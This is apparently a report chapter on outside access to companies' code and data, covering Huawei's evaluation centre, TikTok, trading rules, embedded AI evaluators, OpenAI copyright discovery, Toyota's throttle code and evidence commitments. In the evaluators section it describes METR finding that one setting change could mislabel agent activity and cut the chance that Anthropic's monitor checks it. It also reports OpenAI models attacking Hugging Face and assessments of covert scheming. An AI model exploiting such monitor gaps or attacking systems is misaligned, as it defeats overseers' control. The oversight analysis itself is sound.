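The 2018 figures come from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The pandemic explains much of the fall in 2020, because staff could do the core work only inside the secure building. The centre was permanent, but it looked at any one product only occasionally, aiming to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. If evaluations were exactly two years apart, a new fault would go unexamined for a year on average.

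Huawei's way of releasing software added to the centre's work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes five versions of one 5G base station in use across four British operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but its updates changed the code so much that the centre had to analyse different code for each operator. The centre also had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it couldn't rely on anyone else's analysis.

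The reviewers also struggled to show that they were reading the right code. The NCSC wanted the centre to compile the source code it held and get the same program that was running in British networks. Two compilations of identical code can differ because of a changed setting or a newer version of a tool, so the company has to control the whole process. The NCSC intended every product in the UK to have "repeatable builds", according to an oversight report quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed a match for eight builds. Each still required a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep doing this.

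The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020 Huawei supplied products that met the standard for eight builds, as planned. Huawei also promised matching code for all official versions of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

The centre found many faults. In 2019 it discovered critical weaknesses in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network, and British operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect themselves. Huawei's repair introduced another major fault, so the NCSC demanded that the company fully rewrite the poorly written code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed everything the centre had reported that year, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

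Repairs to equipment already in use were slow. Huawei's products contained an old operating system whose supplier was about to end normal support. Repairs in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC discovered the problem. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with.

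For several years the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. The NCSC said even this much assurance was possible only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. It also concluded that poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state, had caused the defects.

Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no serious problem. Its audit for 2020 found that six of the centre's nine requests for hardware had arrived late, and that the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had lapsed for a time. More seriously, a contractual matter that year limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board said this must not happen again. Permanent access loses much of its value if the overseer can't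 choose what to examine.

In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. New US sanctions were forcing Huawei to replace American components. The NCSC doubted that it and the centre could provide enough assurance for some of the redesigned products, even though the centre had learned a great deal about the old designs in ten years of access.

### TikTok's two billion lines

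In 2022 the video app TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the US government a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. The software company Oracle would store American users' data, inspect TikTok's source code and compile the app from the inspected code. By compiling the app itself, Oracle would have avoided much of the matching problem that the reviewers in Banbury faced. TikTok began carrying out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

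The government rejected the plan. In court papers in *TikTok v. Garland*, it said the source code had about two billion lines, roughly 40 times as many as Windows, and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. Oracle could have found something useful sooner by starting with the code that handles personal data or chooses videos. But TikTok's engineers would have kept changing the code, so much of Oracle's early work would have been out of date by the time it finished.

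On 6 December 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a US ban on the app. The judges deferred to the government's view that it lacked the means to monitor the proposed agreement and couldn't trust ByteDance to comply. The Supreme Court also upheld the law in January 2025. Neither ruling shows that Oracle's review would have failed. The government feared deliberate deception by a company under foreign pressure, which is much harder to find in code than an ordinary mistake.

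A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. It is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud, and to review and validate the source code continuously with Oracle's help. The kind of review that the government had considered inadequate continues under different owners. Oracle owns 15% of the venture and sells it computing services, so it has a financial interest in the business whose code it checks. Even if Oracle's engineers are scrupulous, outsiders have less reason to rely on their findings than on those of a reviewer with no stake in the company.

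### Regulation AT

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American markets in contracts for things such as oil and wheat, proposed a standing right to inspect trading firms' source code. Under its Regulation AT (for "automated trading"), firms that traded by algorithm would have had to keep their source code in a repository and open it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, as they already did with ordinary business records. Officials would not have needed a subpoena, a legal demand that a company can challenge in court.

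Trading firms were furious about routine CFTC access to their code without any stated suspicion, though they did not object to the CFTC seeing code in an investigation, which it could already do. A trading algorithm can be a firm's most valuable possession, and a rival who saw it could copy it or trade against it. Firms worried about leaks from government computers and about officials who might later work for a competitor. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, who later became the CFTC's chairman, objected strongly to dropping the subpoena requirement.

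The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Officials would have needed a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information that the commissioners had to approve by a vote. A new threshold based on trading volume would have cut the number of firms covered from an estimated 420 to about 120. The changes didn't satisfy the critics, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in June 2020. Its replacement was a set of broad principles that require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading and give officials no new right to see traders' code.

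Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether the CFTC would have used the access well. The CFTC had far too few programmers to read the code of 420 firms, so it would probably have opened the repositories mostly after something went wrong. In that case, the rule's main benefit might have been requiring firms to preserve their code. The CFTC might have met less resistance if it had required only that and relied on subpoenas for access.

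### Outside evaluators move in

AI developers began letting outsiders work on their premises in 2026, though no law required it. In March METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Changing a single setting, for example, could mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR said this would have been hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

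A second visit went less well. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But they did get OpenAI to explain how it had assembled the datasets and to supply a fuller set of transcripts, both of which would have taken longer from outside.

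In September the companies promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". This appeared to mean that evaluators would be able to see the code, the training data and most of what employees told each other about them.

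Both sides then set out conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. It warned that this might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for such work, published minimum conditions for a credible assessment. OpenAI's own principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company has not done something it promised.

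Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior researchers on model safety. If the company refused a request, it would have to say why. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that under a voluntary scheme, a developer that invites evaluators in may get bad publicity or legal trouble from what they find, while one that refuses avoids both.

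### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to so far

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic said some information, such as details of its computing power and training, was too sensitive to publish, and that it would give evaluators deep access instead. This suggests METR can see at least some information about training, but doesn't establish that it can read all the source code or search the full training dataset.

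OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessments focus on whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend (alignment) and on the safeguards for when it doesn't.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and saved versions from training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
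| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions from that run, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations, to monitor and debug training | The internals of models |

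Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying assessors may receive source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs". The terms for Apollo's first stage include training data, but source code is not in the specific lists for that stage, METR's first assessment or Transluce's pilot. An assessor might still see some code while working, but none of the three sets of terms includes a standing right to read it.

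The visits are also temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. That is 24 person-months, far more than METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, but a bank team of 15 works 180 person-months every year. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI has said it intends to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. METR's first assessment covers one training run. So far OpenAI has agreed to a series of long inspections, and an overseer who wanted permanent access would need to negotiate each new visit before the previous one ended.

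Critics noticed that this access differed from what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This removes much of the benefit of working on site, because an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

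Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo won't be able to reach a firm conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge but is glad they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the assessors are credible. That seems a fair judgment of a first attempt. The scope of the next round will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

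### Who may publish the findings

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes material, it can explain how the omission affects what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

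Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Their agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the summer's incidents involved such models. Transluce will, however, send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where it can also take disputes over access. It has no legal power to demand documents, but it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which can make a refusal embarrassing.

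Money and ownership affect how far readers can trust the results. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Oracle would not meet that standard at TikTok because it holds shares there. Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

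METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to compare how they handle the same problem, as bank supervisors do when they examine several banks at once. But if METR became too friendly with the industry, the public would lose an independent view of two leading developers. More evaluators would reduce that risk, but few organisations are currently qualified, and Charnock and colleagues think some may need to take staff away from testing models before release to do this work.

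### Auditors by the end of the year

A third set of outsiders, external auditors, is due almost immediately. On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work a month before there is an agreed standard to check against.

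The deadline sets when a company must have an auditor, but the company and the auditor still have to agree on how much code or training data the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and who may publish the results. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of how it is meeting the Accord. If the government accepts that, companies could comply with a few short projects on topics they have approved. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the state's rules on safety frameworks, so they can't end the audits simply because they disliked the last one.

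## Review after harm or a dispute

A reviewer who arrives after harm starts with a known event, such as a crash, a copied article or a batch of unfair rejections, while an annual auditor has to look for problems that may not exist. Lawsuits over such harms revealed, for example, that OpenAI trained some of its early models on pirated books.

### From the event to a finding

Suppose the rejected applicants sue the lender after two years. Under US law, the lender must preserve evidence as soon as it knows, or should know, that the material may matter in a lawsuit, even if no judge is involved yet. It must also suspend its routine deletion. The applicants' lawyers then demand the code, the training data and the records of past decisions. The lender objects that the request is too broad, too expensive or a threat to its secrets, and the two sides negotiate or ask a judge to decide.

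An expert can then examine the material and write a report. The lender's expert usually writes another, and lawyers question both experts under oath. A court can use the findings to award damages, and a regulator can use them to justify a fine or a recall. Most lawsuits settle before trial, so often the findings affect only the size of the settlement and the public never sees them.

After harm has occurred, a reviewer can investigate a precise question. An inspector before release has to ask whether the model will be fair to everyone who might apply. After a rejection, the applicants' expert can ask why version 1.0 rejected one woman on 3 March, then rerun her application with a different postcode to see whether the answer changes. The drawback is that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable, so an expert may judge an ordinary engineering choice too harshly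 once it has hurt someone.

Some of the evidence will probably be gone by then. To explain the rejection fully, the expert needs the woman's application as the lender received it, version 1.0 of the model, its training data, and an engineer who remembers why the team dropped certain records. If each has an independent 80% chance of still being available after two years, the chance of having all four is only 41% (0.8^4). An expert can still learn a lot from three of them, but the lender may have influenced which one is missing.

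### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, accusing it of copying millions of articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other news publishers filed similar suits, and a group of authors sued over their books. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether their works were in the training data and whether ChatGPT reproduces them for users.

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for a complete list of the items in the datasets, but OpenAI offered an inspection instead. According to Futurism, the authors' representatives could view the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. The news publishers got a similar arrangement after OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently.

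The inspection went badly. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that they had nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software. eDiscovery Today (2024) reports that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by late November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results on one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) set aside for the inspection. The engineers recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure.

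OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times shouldn't have used for storage, and the Times only needed to rerun its searches. Neither side claims that OpenAI lost any training data. But the experts had kept their working files on a machine that the company under review could alter, and a backup under the court's control would have avoided most of the argument. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

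The News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI had already run such searches for an internal project called Giraffe, which studied how often its models "regurgitate" training text, or reproduce it in their answers. They say this emerged only on 8 April 2026, when an OpenAI witness testified for the second time, six weeks after evidence gathering had ended. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

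Outsiders can't easily judge this dispute, because the motion is one side's account and the public version blacks out much of the key testimony. The publishers have some support from the court, which found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" their first attempt to question the same witness. If the publishers' allegation is right, the months in the San Francisco room were largely unnecessary. An overseer in a similar position would do well to start by asking the company which searches it has already run, and preferably to get the answer under oath.

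### The deleted book datasets

The authors faced a bigger gap in the evidence. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the district judge in charge of the case, sets out the history. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI turned the downloads into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had not trained any currently available model on books from LibGen.

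The authors' lawyers learned of the deletion in March 2024, when OpenAI said the reason was "non-use". In January 2025 a company lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI then blocked further questions, because US law keeps a client's requests for legal advice confidential, and in June 2025 it tried to withdraw the "non-use" explanation. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection to Discovery Order* (2025), a brief for the authors, says OpenAI took five inconsistent positions. It also says the datasets were still in use when OpenAI deleted them, and that OpenAI has never deleted any other training dataset.

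Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, sided with the authors in November 2025. She ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep its lawyers' messages about the deletion confidential, and ordered it to disclose them. Stein set the order aside on 6 February 2026. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" don't reveal any legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up that right by writing them.

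Class Plaintiffs' later *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that OpenAI deleted the files because of legal concerns. The reason matters because it might show that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. That would be up to $29.1 million for the 194 works in the brief, and the plaintiffs hope to represent many other writers too.

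The deletion was less damaging than it first appeared. OpenAI recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who could then search for their books, though they say the versions are incomplete. But the two sides had spent almost two years arguing over why the files were deleted.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers needed records of real conversations to establish whether ChatGPT reproduces articles for its users, because searching the training data can't show this. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting those records. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) largely ended that duty in October.

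OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later proposed a sample of 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over even those, arguing that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate (OpenAI, 2025). The concern was reasonable, since most of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. But OpenAI had already agreed to a sample and had been removing names and other personal details from it. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld the order to produce it.

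OpenAI had already delivered a first version on 15 December, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". A more readable version followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations, or one in about 830,000. The experts for the Times and the Daily News group found a similar rate, and the longest match anyone identified was 43 words. Even this low rate could mean a lot of copying, because OpenAI has handled tens of billions of conversations. At the same rate, ten billion would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies.

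The publishers also dispute the sample, saying that OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen. The missing two million would have to contain copies at roughly 90 times the rate in the rest to raise the total number of copies tenfold. That would be surprising if OpenAI lost them at random, but less so if users had deleted them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Stein thought it fair to infer that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

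OpenAI also introduced a filter to block regurgitation, so later conversations may not show much about how the models behaved without it. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI told the publishers that 78 million of those conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025, but the publishers apparently hadn't recognized them.

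Experts on both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. Those working for three groups of publishers sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that OpenAI doesn't offer to the public. OpenAI says they got the models to reproduce parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. A court assessing harm to newspapers probably cares more about the conversations, which show what the models did for ordinary users. An overseer worried about deliberate misuse would care more about these tests, which show what a model can be pushed into doing.

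In their July motion, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat substantial regurgitation as proved. OpenAI was still relying on the sample in September, when both sides asked Stein to rule on central issues without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers, who say OpenAI copied 10.8 million works, were still waiting for that ruling on 2 November. The dispute over evidence alone had taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings.

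### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle code

A reviewer with good access and a precise question can still reach a conclusion that others reject. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration. The cars' electronic throttles used software to translate pedal position into engine power, so many people suspected a bug. Two teams examined the software of the 2005 Camry, one for the US road-safety regulator and one for the victims of a 2007 crash in Oklahoma.

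| | NASA, for the regulator | Experts for the crash victims |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | About 10 months, ending in February 2011 | About 18 months, before a trial in October 2013 |
| Access | More than 280,000 lines of code, test cars and Toyota's engineers | Source code in a guarded room without internet access |
| Question | Could the electronics cause dangerous acceleration? | Did a software defect cause this crash? |
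| Finding | No electronic fault found that would do so | Software faults could open the throttle and disable safeguards |

The regulator announced that sticking pedals and badly fitted floor mats were the only causes it had found for dangerous acceleration. NASA was more careful, warning in its report that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that a lack of proof that it had done so did not clear it.

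Michael Barr, the victims' main software expert, testified that NASA had relied on some wrong information. NASA believed the main processor's memory could correct its own errors, but Barr found that the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. Toyota had also said that the software used at most 41% of its stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished work. Barr put the peak at 94%, without counting certain functions that call themselves. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite neighbouring data.

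Barr also found that one part of the program controlled the throttle and ran many of the safeguards. If a memory error stopped that part, the throttle could stay open and those safeguards would stop too. The jury held Toyota responsible and awarded $3 million to the injured driver and the family of the passenger who died. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Toyota maintained that nobody had shown its software caused a real crash. Barr's team had shown how the failure could happen, but could not recover the car's memory from the moment of the crash. Such a fault may leave no trace once the engine restarts. The regulator didn't change its conclusion, and a National Research Council committee found in 2012 that the regulator had been justified in closing its investigation.

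The two reviews conflict less than the headlines suggested. NASA was looking for a fault it could demonstrate, while an American civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not. Barr's team also had more time, could build on NASA's work and worked for people who would benefit if it found a fault. Its clients' interest in the outcome is a reason for caution about its conclusions, but probably also explains why the team checked claims that NASA had accepted. A regulator that can't conduct an 18-month review could at least have someone independently test the company's most important technical answers.

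### French prosecutors and X's algorithm

In the OpenAI and Toyota cases, the companies eventually gave outsiders access, but the social network X refused. In January 2025 Paris prosecutors received two complaints, one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel, alleging that X had changed its recommendation algorithm in ways that distorted public debate. In July they opened a police investigation into two suspected offences: tampering with an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organised group.

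According to X, investigators asked for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts for experts to analyse. X said it had a legal right to refuse, called the investigation politically motivated, and argued that handing over the data would threaten users' privacy. It also objected to two researchers it said would do the analysis, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, because of Chavalarias's role in a campaign that encouraged people to leave X. Panahi said he was not involved in the investigation.

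Prosecutors can easily resolve an objection to a particular expert by appointing somebody else. The breadth of the request is a more serious problem. X has hundreds of millions of users, most of them outside France, and investigators could probably answer many of their questions with a sample of posts and a record of what X recommended.

A live feed also shows what the system does today, whereas the complaints were about earlier changes. To investigate those, prosecutors would need the old code and model weights, and a record of when engineers changed them. X published the code of a rebuilt recommendation system in January 2026, but that code does little to show what the company did a year earlier.

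Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. By then the inquiry also covered sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by X's chatbot, Grok. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, X's owner, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. Neither lives in France, and investigators searching the Paris office can obtain only what staff there hold or can open. Prosecutors may have more forceful tools than any regulator, but these work much better when the servers and engineers are in the prosecutors' own country.

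### What injured people can demand in Europe

American courts let each side demand a great deal of evidence from the other. In much of Europe a claimant gets far less, so someone injured by an AI product might never see the records that would prove their case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more access to evidence for some kinds of harm. It also treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless.

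Suppose an insulin pump with AI software gives a patient a dangerous dose. If the patient sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court could also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when it consists of long software logs.

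The patient normally has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the pump breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury.

Once the patient proves a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. If the patient still finds it excessively difficult to prove the case after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

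A company that withholds its code therefore risks losing the case. However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has. A manufacturer that routinely deleted its logs could argue that it has nothing to disclose, and the patient would then have to rely on the other presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so the first court decisions are probably years away. An older product can count as new if an update substantially modifies it.

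The directive doesn't help the lender's rejected applicants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial losses such as a higher interest rate.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit if the company had already refused a request. Courts could also have ordered them to preserve evidence. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty of care the evidence was meant to prove.

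The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. Rejected applicants now depend on national rules and existing discrimination law, which can also shift the burden of proof but leave access to code and data largely to each country's courts. The proposal would have given them a way to see the evidence before deciding whether to sue, though they would still have had to show that the lender was at fault.

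### Harm that comes too late or goes unnoticed

Overseers who wait for harm before reviewing can concentrate their effort on the cases where it occurred, as the model of audits triggered by bad outcomes predicts. This makes a review as long as the 18 months spent on Toyota's code feasible. Reviewers also tend to have a strong reason to be thorough, because someone has been hurt and the other side will attack any mistake.

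Review after harm comes too late to prevent that harm. The family of the passenger who died in Oklahoma waited six years for a verdict. A court can order compensation for a lost job or a copied book, but it can't undo a death or make stolen model weights secret again. If an AI system helped someone kill thousands of people, the main use of a later review would be to prevent a second attack. That would require the findings to reach other developers, but companies often settle on condition that the details stay secret. Barr's report on Toyota runs to about 800 pages, and the public knows it mainly through his testimony.

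Some harm never leads to a review because nobody notices it. Suppose the lender's model rejects 52% of applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another. A statistician would need about 10,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a rejected applicant has only their own. The newspapers could search for their own sentences in ChatGPT's answers, but a loan applicant has nothing comparable to check. The lender could run the comparison in an afternoon, but it might prefer not to know about a problem. A regulator that already monitors lenders' results wouldn't have to wait for a complaint.

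## Records that allow a later review

An investigation after harm depends on the records that survive, and most of these are easy to save at the time. Whenever the lender releases a new version of its model, it could save a frozen record, a set of files that nobody edits afterwards. An outsider could then use the record to reconstruct what the lender did.

| What the lender keeps | What a later reviewer can do with it |
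|---|---|
| Code version | Run the same cleaning and training programs |
| List of datasets | Find out what the model learned from and what the lender dropped |
| Settings | Repeat the training as the engineers ran it |
| Random seeds | Recreate the starting weights and the order of the data |
| Intermediate weights | Check one part of the training without repeating the rest |
| Test results | See which faults the lender knew about before release |
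| Approvals | Find out who allowed the release, and on what evidence |
| Version in use on each date | Match a decision to the model that made it |

A random seed is a number that a program uses to generate its apparently random choices, so using the same seed again reproduces the same choices. The last row is easy to overlook, but without it a reviewer could have ten preserved versions and no way to tell which one rejected a woman on 3 March. If the lender was testing two versions at once, it also has to record which version handled each applicant.

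A reviewer with a full set of files may still suspect that the lender edited them after the lawsuit began. A cryptographic commitment can largely remove that suspicion.

### A tree of fingerprints

The lender starts by fingerprinting its files, as gambling laboratories do with a slot machine's program. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody has published a way to find two different files with the same fingerprint.

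Suppose the lender has four documents, A, B, C and D. It calculates a fingerprint for each. It joins the fingerprints of A and B and calculates a new fingerprint from the pair, then does the same for C and D. It combines those two results into a single fingerprint, called the root. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. The lender sends the root to the regulator, which stores it with the date and learns nothing about the documents.

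Two years later, an expert asks for document C. The lender hands it over with the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B, so the expert never sees A, B or D themselves. The expert calculates C's fingerprint, combines it with D's, combines the result with the fingerprint for A and B, and compares the answer with the root the regulator has held all along. If the lender has changed a single character of C, the answer won't match the root.

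Doubling the number of documents adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A billion documents take about 30 doublings, so proving that one of them is in the tree takes about 30 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies the method to training sets, adds a secret random number to whatever the company commits to. Without that number, someone who knew that an entry recorded an applicant's religion could fingerprint each possible answer and see which one matched.

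The method is well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, as a precedent. Those logs can also prove that a new root keeps everything an earlier root covered and only adds to it. The lender could send its regulator a new root every day with such a proof, and a year of roots would take less than 12 kilobytes.

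Even a regulator with very few staff could therefore secure evidence continuously and decide much later whether to look at it. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, proposes separating collection from review in the same way. Its system would capture and commit to evidence first, and evaluators would later examine a random sample of it.

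### What a commitment can't show

The root establishes that certain files existed by a certain date and haven't changed since, but not that they are accurate or that the lender included every record. If the lender removed 5,000 embarrassing loan records before building the tree, every later proof would still work.

The regulator can look for omissions by comparing the tree with information that the lender doesn't control or that it reported for another purpose. For instance, the number of loans in the tree should match the number in the lender's accounts for the same years. The lender can also prove that a document is absent from the tree. If it has sorted the fingerprints, it can reveal the two adjacent ones that the document's fingerprint would fall between. But the lender may have trained the model on the document without listing it, or listed a copy with one altered comma, which would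 have a completely different fingerprint.

A root also can't restore a deleted file, though it can help identify a recovered one. If OpenAI had lodged roots for its two book datasets before deleting the datasets, the authors suing OpenAI could have checked whether the versions it recovered were complete.

### Replaying parts of the training

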